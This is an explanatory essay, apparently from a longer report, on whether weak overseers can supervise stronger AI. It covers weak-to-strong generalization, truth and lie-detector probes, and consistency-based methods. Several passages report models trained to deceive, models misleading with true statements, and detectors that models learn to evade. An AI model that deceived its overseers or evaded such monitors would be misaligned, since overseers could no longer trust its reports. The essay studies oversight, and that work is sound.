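In the code example, 40 of the reviewer's 60 misses involved empty lists, and the other 20 were scattered unpredictably. Optimists and sceptics both expect a strong student to flag most of the scattered flaws, but they disagree about the empty-list flaws. Optimists expect the student to flag these too, because "this program has a flaw" is a more natural concept for it than "this program has a flaw that doesn't involve empty lists". Sceptics expect the student to learn the exception, and to learn it more thoroughly as models become more capable and train for longer.

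### When disagreement guarantees an improvement

A student that copied every label would be exactly as wrong as its supervisor, so it can only improve by disagreeing. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when disagreement guarantees an improvement. They measure the distance between two sets of answers by the average squared difference, and call the distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels the *misfit*. Their theorem is

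student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose the reviewer gives each program a probability of being correct, and the average squared error of these probabilities is 0.25. After training, the average squared difference between the student's probabilities and the reviewer's is 0.10. The student's error is then at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The measure of error is the squared difference.
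- The set of rules the student can learn is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two rules in the set is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only a network's last layer, but not in general if it changes the whole network.
- Training finds the rule in this set that best fits the supervisor's labels.
- The true rule is also in the set.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The trained student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor's labels. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

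*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, which includes yes-or-no labels. It also replaced the convexity assumption with a mixture of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the mixture grows.

The original bound also needs extra error terms when data is limited or the student can only approximate the truth, and these terms can matter. In one of Charikar and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to predict a chemical property of molecules from eight different weak supervisors. In all eight cases, the student's error was larger than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In one case, it was 1.07 when the formula gave 0.90. The formula still identified the supervisor that produced the best student.

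The theorem's fourth assumption is hard to check, which limits its usefulness even though an overseer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles and had the stronger model label data for the weaker one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe two imaginary situations that differ only in the true answers. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical, so the misfit is 1 in both. But the student's error is lower than the supervisor's in one situation (8.25 against 11.25) and higher in the other (4.25 against 3.25). An overseer can't tell which situation they are in from any amount of unlabelled data. They can tell with some correct labels, and in the linear models that Li and Cai study, the number needed doesn't depend on the size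 of the student's representation.

### How similar cases correct a mistake

The misfit theorem gives the size of the improvement but doesn't explain why a student would reject the wrong labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation based on similar examples. Its supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label.

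Suppose a critic writes that a film is an incredible waste of time, and the rule labels this review positive. Other reviews make much the same complaint using the word "horrible", and the rule labels those correctly. If the student treats reviews with similar meanings alike, it can match the wrong label only by getting many of the correctly labelled reviews wrong. That would increase its total training loss, so the student does better by rejecting the wrong label.

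This requires that the wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property Lang and colleagues call *expansion*, and that the student usually give neighbours the same answer. A student that only counts words fails the second condition. It can reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", without learning anything else.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory with a simple classifier as the student, built on top of a pretrained model's representation of each review. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student got at most 4% of them wrong in any of five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. Their bound had indicated a correction only for the negative reviews, where they estimated expansion at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the positive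 ones.

### When the student can reproduce the errors

If a student can represent its supervisor's errors exactly, all four of Charikar and colleagues' assumptions may still hold. Training then reduces the misfit to zero, and the bound in the example above becomes 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the student will improve on its supervisor.

The assumptions in Lang and colleagues' theory do not hold when the supervisor's mistakes fall on a group of similar cases. A student that reproduces isolated mistakes must answer differently on those cases than on their neighbours, so it no longer treats similar cases alike. If the mistakes form a group, the supervisor is wrong on the neighbours too, and the student can copy the mistakes while still treating similar cases alike. For example, programs that fail on an empty list resemble one another, and the reviewer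 passes 40 out of 50 such programs. The theory also assumes that the supervisor is right more than half the time within each group of cases, which is true of flawed programs as a whole but not of the empty-list group.

Li and Cai show that, in linear models, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the student will learn. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

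Other theoretical results are mixed. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which training adjusts only the last layer. It finds that the student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data accumulates, even if the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels does not lead to the truth however much data there is. The two papers make different assumptions about the errors, and neither setting is close to a language model learning from a person. The optimistic theories often rely on something that stops the student from copying every error. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists heavier penalties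 on the student and early stopping among the usual explanations.

### Which mistakes students copied

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Burns and colleagues, who found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did on the language tasks. This is surprising because training rewarded all the students for agreeing, and the larger ones had more capacity to learn the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

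However, the students did copy some mistakes, and they copied more as training continued. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, or by about 5 with the confidence loss, but a real overseer could not identify that moment. Burns and colleagues also point out that, with unlimited data, ordinary training on weak labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly.

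They then varied the kind of error while keeping its frequency the same. They recorded a model's activations on science questions and trained weak supervisors on only some of the activation values. A student that used all the values could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly, and it was little more accurate than they were. When the labels were wrong just as often but at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

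In the most informative version, which combined the two, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This is what the sceptics expect for the scattered flaws and the empty-list flaws. But the student was only a linear classifier on fixed activations, so the result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning a whole language model.

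In another experiment, which did use whole models, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Copying the supervisor then required no skill, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real improvement. This is an extreme case, since no reviewer writes their verdict into the program, but it shows that the earlier gains depended on the supervisor's answers being hard to predict.

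### Supervisors faced with unfamiliar data

A supervisor usually makes more mistakes on cases unlike those it learned from, and those mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of digital corruption. They trained a strong model on these labels and tested it on photographs with the same corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor.

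The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as it continues training. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct labels. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task. But the first step assumes that supervisors who agree are probably right. If every reviewer on a team has learned to ignore empty lists, they will all approve programs that fail on empty lists, and the student will start by learning their shared mistake.

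Supervisors can also learn a misleading shortcut. Photographs of cows usually show grass and photographs of camels usually show sand, so a weak supervisor may label photographs by the background instead of the animal. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when unusual cases, such as a cow on sand, make up different shares of the supervisor's and student's data. Its theory guarantees an improvement with enough weak labels if the shares are equal, but if they differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. For example, if unusual cases make up 5% of the supervisor's data, increasing their share of the student's data from 15% to 45% raises the squared difference from 0.01 to 0.16.

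Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. The results are still a bad sign for oversight, because people would use weak-to-strong training for work unlike anything they have judged before.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Another worry is that the supervisor and the student may be wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this by refining an older formula:

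similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the older version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, which is more than half of each model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

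Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models, strong models gained more from a weaker supervisor's labels on tasks where the two models differed more. The likely reason is that each model has learned things the other hasn't. They also found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. If both patterns hold, a strong model will gain less from another strong model's labels, and its supervisor will be less likely to detect its mistakes.

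When language models graded other models' answers without an answer key, they also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model got more of the questions right in a multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

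This is compatible with the finding by Burns and colleagues that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because they paired students with much smaller supervisors, while the trend towards shared mistakes concerns capable models compared with one another. Together, the two findings complicate bootstrapping, because its small steps pair models that are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

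Language models learn from a lot of text in which people give their opinions, including code reviews, exam answers and arguments about what is true. To predict this text, a model has to learn what people tend to think, including the mistakes they tend to make. Burns and colleagues therefore expect future models to be very good at predicting human judgments. The student models in their experiments, however, had no comparable training in predicting a small language model's labels.

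The most encouraging result, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, could reverse when the labels come from a careful reviewer. Larger students may have copied fewer of a small model's mistakes because those mistakes formed an odd pattern unlike anything in pretraining. What a careful reviewer would say is much more familiar from pretraining, and it fits the reviewer's labels better than the truth does. A larger model can probably predict what reviewers would say more accurately, so it might copy more of their mistakes.

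One reason for optimism is that a model also learns from text in which people correct one another. Programmers have written a great deal about empty lists, so the model may know both that reviewers overlook them and that the programs they approve as a result are flawed. A model that knows this could give the right answer, but training on the reviewer's labels still rewards it for repeating the reviewer's mistakes.

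Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. No published study appears to have done this by October 2026, or to have run a comparable test with adults. The nearest evidence is Wen and colleagues' blog-author task, in which human labels failed to bring out the model's full ability, but the researchers were not testing which human mistakes it copied. The 2026 experiments with weak labels have mostly still used small models as supervisors, often with a modest size gap between supervisor and student. Anthropic's agents worked with a student eight times the size of its supervisor, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one 13 times larger. Both gaps are far smaller than the widest in OpenAI's 2023 experiments.

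### The result that would settle it

A decisive experiment would need real people as supervisors, on a task where they make predictable mistakes and researchers know the right answers. The pretraining text should not contain those answers, because the student model might have memorized them. Researchers would train student models of very different sizes on the people's labels, and train a second group on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. They would continue training well past the point where accuracy usually peaks.

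The key measurement is how often each student repeats the human labelers' predictable mistakes, compared with how often the same model made them before fine-tuning. Suppose the labelers approve 1,000 programs that fail on an empty list. If a small student approves 600 of them, and the largest approves 100 and stays near that level as training continues, the optimists are right about the kind of error that matters most. If the largest student approves 900, or starts at 100 and climbs towards 900 with more training, the labels are turning a capable model into an overseer simulator, and a more capable model would only imitate its overseer better.

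## Do explanations of a model's internals need verifying in their turn?

If training on people's labels turns a strong model into an overseer simulator, its answers are not much use, but its activations may still contain the truth. An overseer could then rely on a probe, or on a written description of what the activations represent, but somebody has to judge whether the probe is right. Suppose the code reviewer can't tell whether a program works, and a probe gives a 93% chance that it has a flaw. The reviewer can't check that estimate either.

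Defenders of interpretability reply that researchers can test an explanation by intervention. If a pattern of activations really represents a flaw, altering the pattern should change the model's behaviour in a way researchers can predict. Checking the prediction may be much easier than judging the program.

The overseer needs an explanation of the model's internals that is accurate and leaves out nothing important, and then has to draw the right conclusion from it. Intervening on those internals mostly helps with accuracy, and even then the results can mislead.

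### Testing an explanation by changing the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine someone about to go out in the rain who asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers think they have found the activations that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. They push those activations towards "false" and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the researchers are probably right about what the activations do.

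Similar interventions have worked in real models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which pushing activations along a "truth" direction made models' answers more truthful.

This kind of test could suit the code reviewer well. Suppose that, according to a description of the model's internals, the model has noticed that a program crashes on an empty list and so avoids giving it one. If the description is right and researchers remove the model's representation of this bug, the model should start giving the program empty lists. The program should then crash, which the reviewer can recognise without understanding the code.

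A probe that only reports "flawed" is harder to test. Pushing the activations towards "flawed" may well make the model call the program flawed, but the same would happen if the pattern represented the answer the model was about to give or its prediction of the reviewer's verdict.

Herrmann and Levinstein contrast beliefs with grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are" as the next word. The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it also depends on the model's goals. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two behave very differently.

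### Two probes that pass the same test

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to show how easily researchers can misread a probe. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewarded a model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it deceived every rival. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, which means it almost always ranked the two bit values in the wrong order.

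The probe could have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the true bit, because the two are always the same with allies. With rivals, they are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

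Ordinary validation can miss this problem. In another model, which was told to deceive rivals, two probes scored 100% on new conversations with allies. When rivals replaced allies in the same conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. ARC's two reporters posed the same problem.

The remedy is to train the probe on correctly labelled examples of deception, but an overseer may have none from a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Using earlier layers may help. In the deceptive models for which Jayabahu plots every layer, the probe trained only on allies also recovered the truth perfectly at some earlier layers. This fits Mallen and colleagues' advice to use the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one.

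The successful probe may also have been reading a copy of the prompt, which stated the bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A newly trained probe could still read the bit, but only in later layers. When Jayabahu reused a probe direction from the easier version on one model, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.282.

An overseer who compared the probes by intervention and chose the one with the greater effect on behaviour would have chosen the worse truth detector. In a model instructed to deceive, Jayabahu pushed the activations along each probe's direction and measured how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Depending on the size of the push, the model told the truth 16% to 93% of the time with the direction from the probe trained only on allies, but only 37% to 52% of the time with the direction from the better detector.

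This isn't very surprising, because a pattern that represents the planned answer should affect the answer more than one that represents the truth. Jayabahu cautions that these pushes were the same in every conversation, so their effect could come from either the use of a truth feature or a general bias towards one answer.

### Readings that failed wider tests

A small change in wording can make a probe fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. On scientific facts, a probe at the model's last layer was 82.6% accurate. When they negated the facts, changing "the earth orbits the sun" to "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised it only to 52.6%.

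They argue that adding more kinds of sentence will never fully solve this. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements tend to share other properties. A probe might learn to detect "true and easy to verify online" or "commonly believed" and still score very well. For the code reviewer, the equivalent would be "contains no flaw that reviewers usually find".

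Later detectors have had similar trouble. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them on models that lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which their chains of thought confirmed. The two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities all did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Part of that success came from how Cooney confirmed the beliefs, which favoured beliefs a reader could find in the chain of thought. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

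Training a model against a detector can also teach the model to evade it, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports.

### Descriptions that repeat the input

A description of a model's activations in words may contain nothing that the overseer couldn't have learned from the model's input, even if it seems easier to judge than a score. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods in which a second language model answers questions about the activations of a first. The questions came from a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. For example, the second model had to name the currency of a country mentioned in the first model's input.

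For comparison, the researchers gave the describer only the input text, without the activations. With one family of models, it answered 64% of questions correctly, the same as the better of the two methods. With another, it scored 68%, compared with 61% for the better method. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the input from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were often about as good. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a describer has found anything the first model added to the input.

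In another experiment, only the first model was taught facts about invented people, so the describer could get those facts only from the activations. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse experiment, only the describer was taught the facts. A faithful description of the first model's activations would have contained none of them, but the describers drew on their own training and gave the "right" answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the kind of fact.

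Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test, so descriptions can sometimes go beyond the input. For an overseer, a describer that fills gaps from its own knowledge is worse than one that gives no answer. If the code reviewer reads that the model has noticed a flaw, the describer may have added that flaw from its own knowledge, or may have predicted one because programs of that kind often have them.

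### Is there a belief to read?

Calling a reading of a model's internals accurate assumes that the model has something like a belief for the reading to match. Some researchers argue that a language model has nothing like a belief because it only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still keep track of what is true because doing so is useful. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, so experiments are needed to find out whether models track it.

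Even a probe that always identifies the truth may not be reading the model's beliefs. In an analogy from the 2023 paper, someone forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle predicts. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them to buy shares. Similarly, researchers could reverse the output of Jayabahu's failed probe and get nearly perfect readings of the secret bit without learning whether the model relied on the true bit.

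Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | "True and widely believed" fits the same questions |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and don't change when the wording does | Other properties, such as what most people believe, can be coherent too |
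| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A uniform reading could still be of something other than truth |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to output | The effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals |

Existing probes don't clearly meet all four criteria. The negation results count against accuracy and coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. The direction that seems to represent truth can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. They accept that models may have no representation that meets the criteria, and think it would then be much less useful to talk about a model's beliefs.

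Evidence from models' behaviour is more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 differently framed questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

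For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so a single degree of belief seems to summarize well how a capable model responds in these tasks.

This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had beliefs, at least on yes-or-no questions. It helps less in deciding which answer to trust, because a model that always acted on what its reviewer would think could be just as predictable. A correctly read belief can also be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* cites work in which fine-tuning implanted false facts that behaved much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradicted basic world knowledge were fragile.

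### What an accurate reading can leave out

Even a lie detector that caught every falsehood would miss a model that misled its overseer without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. The code model might truthfully report that its program passed all 40 tests but not mention that none of them used an empty list.

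Changing a feature inside a model can show that the feature matters, but not that an explanation based on it is complete. To test completeness, researchers would have to keep only the parts of the computation that the explanation mentions, disrupt the rest, and see whether the model still behaves the same. Even this would cover only the inputs they tried. A rule that applies to one program in 10,000 will probably not come up in a test on 500 programs.

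The timing of a probe also matters. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned about a case, so a probe applied before the reasoning may accurately detect a belief that the model no longer holds when it acts.

If a probe finds nothing, the overseer learns even less. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a very small model could work out where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, a probe had an AUROC of 0.58 and the model's output probabilities had one of 0.54, both close to guessing. The model probably couldn't follow such long paths. But an overseer who gets the same result from a powerful model can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or represents it in a form that the probe misses.

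### Drawing the wrong conclusion from a good reading

Villuri and colleagues' main experiment shows how an accurate probe can lead researchers to the wrong remedy. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical arguments, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid arguments from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

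Most of what the model knew was already available in its output, although an overseer might conclude that the model was concealing it. The model always favoured "yes" over "no", so its answer never changed, but it favoured "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The difference between its scores for the two words therefore distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Changing one number, the cut-off for answering "yes", raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well.

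Probes therefore beat the answer itself by a wide margin, but they beat the output scores by much less, and the difference shrank as models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of the written answer | AUROC of the output scores | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model's accuracy fell partly because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". When models wrote their own conclusions, a simple classifier that used only visible features, such as the answer's length and format, did at least as well as the probes. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe.

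Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, but asking a model directly can work well even when it has been trained to lie. In 2025 Anthropic had models, including some fine-tuned to lie, classify their own statements as truthful or not. Their average AUROC was 0.82, and the best technique Anthropic found reached only 0.88. Before relying on a high probe score, an overseer should find out how well simpler methods, such as asking the model, do on the same cases.

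Experts can also mistake a fact about a prompt for a fact about a model. Several research groups have looked for activations that indicate whether a model is being tested. They subtract the average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, and use the difference as the direction of a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 such directions for each model by pairing each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the wording of the task itself the same.

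Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions built from different tasks with the same wording had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built with different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Whether larger models seemed more or less aware of tests also depended on the wording. Across four models from one family, the correlation between the probe's score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another.

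Two published studies reached opposite conclusions about this trend, and the correlations in both fall within the range that Noël produced by changing the wording alone. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Averaging over many wordings would help, but testing more examples hardly would, because different wordings rank the models differently. Specialists working in good faith overlooked the effect of wording, so an overseer who receives one score from one prompt is unlikely to notice it.

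### Where the burden shrinks and where it only moves

An explanation helps most when it leads to something the overseer can check directly. If it includes the claim that a program crashes on an empty list, the overseer can run the program on an empty list. It doesn't matter whether the claim came from the activations or was a guess, since testing a wrong guess wastes only a minute. The overseer can do one easy check instead of searching the whole program, which restores a verification advantage for that flaw. Flaws that the explanation leaves out are still as hard to find as before.

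Testing a tool can also be worthwhile when it will be used on many answers. Researchers might spend months checking a probe against 1,000 known deceptions and then apply it to a million programs. This takes far less work than judging every program, but it works only if the new cases resemble the tested ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, for example, failed when the only change to the statements was an added "not".

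When an overseer receives only a score, or a claim such as "the model believes this plan is safe", about a case that nobody can check, the tool that produced it needs verifying instead of the answer. The overseer has to trust whoever tested the tool, and that person could test it only on cases with known answers. An intervention may show that the representation the tool reads affects the model's decision. To establish that it represents safety, rather than what the overseer would call safe, researchers need cases where the overseer would misjudge a plan's safety and they know whether the plan is safe.

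An experiment with human reviewers could measure the difference. Researchers would choose programs with flaws that they know about but reviewers usually miss, and split the reviewers into three groups. The first would see each program and the model's verdict. The second would also get the tool's explanation and could ask for interventions. The third would get the same help, but the researchers would have altered the explanations to support the wrong verdict while keeping them equally fluent.

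Suppose the first group judges 60% of the programs correctly and the second 80%. If the third group stays near 60%, the reviewers can recognise a bad explanation, and verification has become easier, provided that checking an explanation takes less time than finding the flaws without one. If the third group falls to 35%, the reviewers are accepting whatever explanation they get. The second group's better score then depends on the tool being right, which the reviewers can't judge any better than they could judge the code.

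## Can a set of answers be consistent and wrong?

A reviewer who can judge neither a model's answers nor an explanation of its internals may still notice when two answers contradict each other, which means at least one of them is wrong. But false answers can also be consistent with each other, so finding no contradictions doesn't prove that any answer is right.

Suppose an event happens one time in ten. One forecaster gives it a 60% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening. The two forecasts add up to 100%, so they are consistent. A second forecaster gives 10% and 80%. These add up to only 90%, so at least one must be wrong.

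The second forecaster is still far more accurate. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Over many such events, the inconsistent forecaster would average 0.095 and the consistent one 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

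Removing the contradiction wouldn't help much either. The smallest change that makes the second forecaster consistent is to move to 15% and 85%. The expected squared error of the two forecasts together then falls from 0.19 to 0.185, though the forecast for the event itself gets slightly worse. The total gain, 0.005, equals the sum of the squared corrections, 0.05² + 0.05². The first forecaster has no contradiction to remove, so this repair would not reduce their very large error.

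### Coherent stories and independent witnesses

Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. All of these sets are consistent, but only one is right. If you also ask the ten opposite questions, there are about a million possible sets. Requiring opposite answers to opposite questions brings the number back to 1,024, but it still allows every possible set of answers to the original ten.

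Many incompatible stories can each be coherent, but at most one is true. Philosophers have long raised this objection to the idea that beliefs are justified because they fit together. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) and *Against Coherence* (Erik Olsson, 2005) use probability theory to study when agreement is evidence of truth. Agreement between sources makes a claim more probable only if the sources are at least somewhat reliable and somewhat independent.

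To see why both conditions matter, suppose that 20% of programs have a flaw. Each reviewer reports a flaw in 70% of the flawed programs and in 30% of the sound ones. The table gives the probability that a program is flawed after one, two or three reviewers report a flaw.

| Reviewers | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat reliable and independent | 37% | 58% | 76% |
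| Somewhat reliable, but the others copy the first | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Independent, but guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Answers from one model are more like copies of one report than independent reports, because they all come from the same network and training text. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If you take the majority answer, you will be wrong nearly 90% of the time when you ask 33 times, and about 98% of the time when you ask 101 times. The extra answers are good evidence of what the model is most likely to answer, but not of whether that answer is right.

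### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training a probe without labels. They based it on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have. The probe's probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question only have to add up to 1, with one of them close to 0.

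Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet both requirements perfectly. Take any rule h that gives each question q a value of 1 or 0, and define a probe that assigns these probabilities to the two versions:

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Both parts of the CCS loss are then zero:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

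confidence loss = [the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q)]² = 0

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h(q).

For example, h could be 1 if the question contains the letter "z" and 0 if it doesn't. "Are cats mammals?" has no "z", so the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1. The answer is wrong, but the probe's loss is as low as that of a perfect truth detector.

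A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. For any such probe and any rule, there is another probe that follows the rule and has exactly the same loss. (Farquhar and colleagues proved this for a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. CCS may therefore still find the truth in practice. If it does, the reason is that truth was easy to find in that model with that prompt, since the loss doesn't favour truth over the letter "z". Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis by Scott Emmons, which found that a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did 97–98% as well as CCS in the original experiments. PCA looks for the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency.

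### The probe that found Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes find. They showed positive and negative film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the modified version, each prompt also gave a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. Probes trained with CCS, PCA and a clustering method accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which may have made her opinion especially prominent.

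When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

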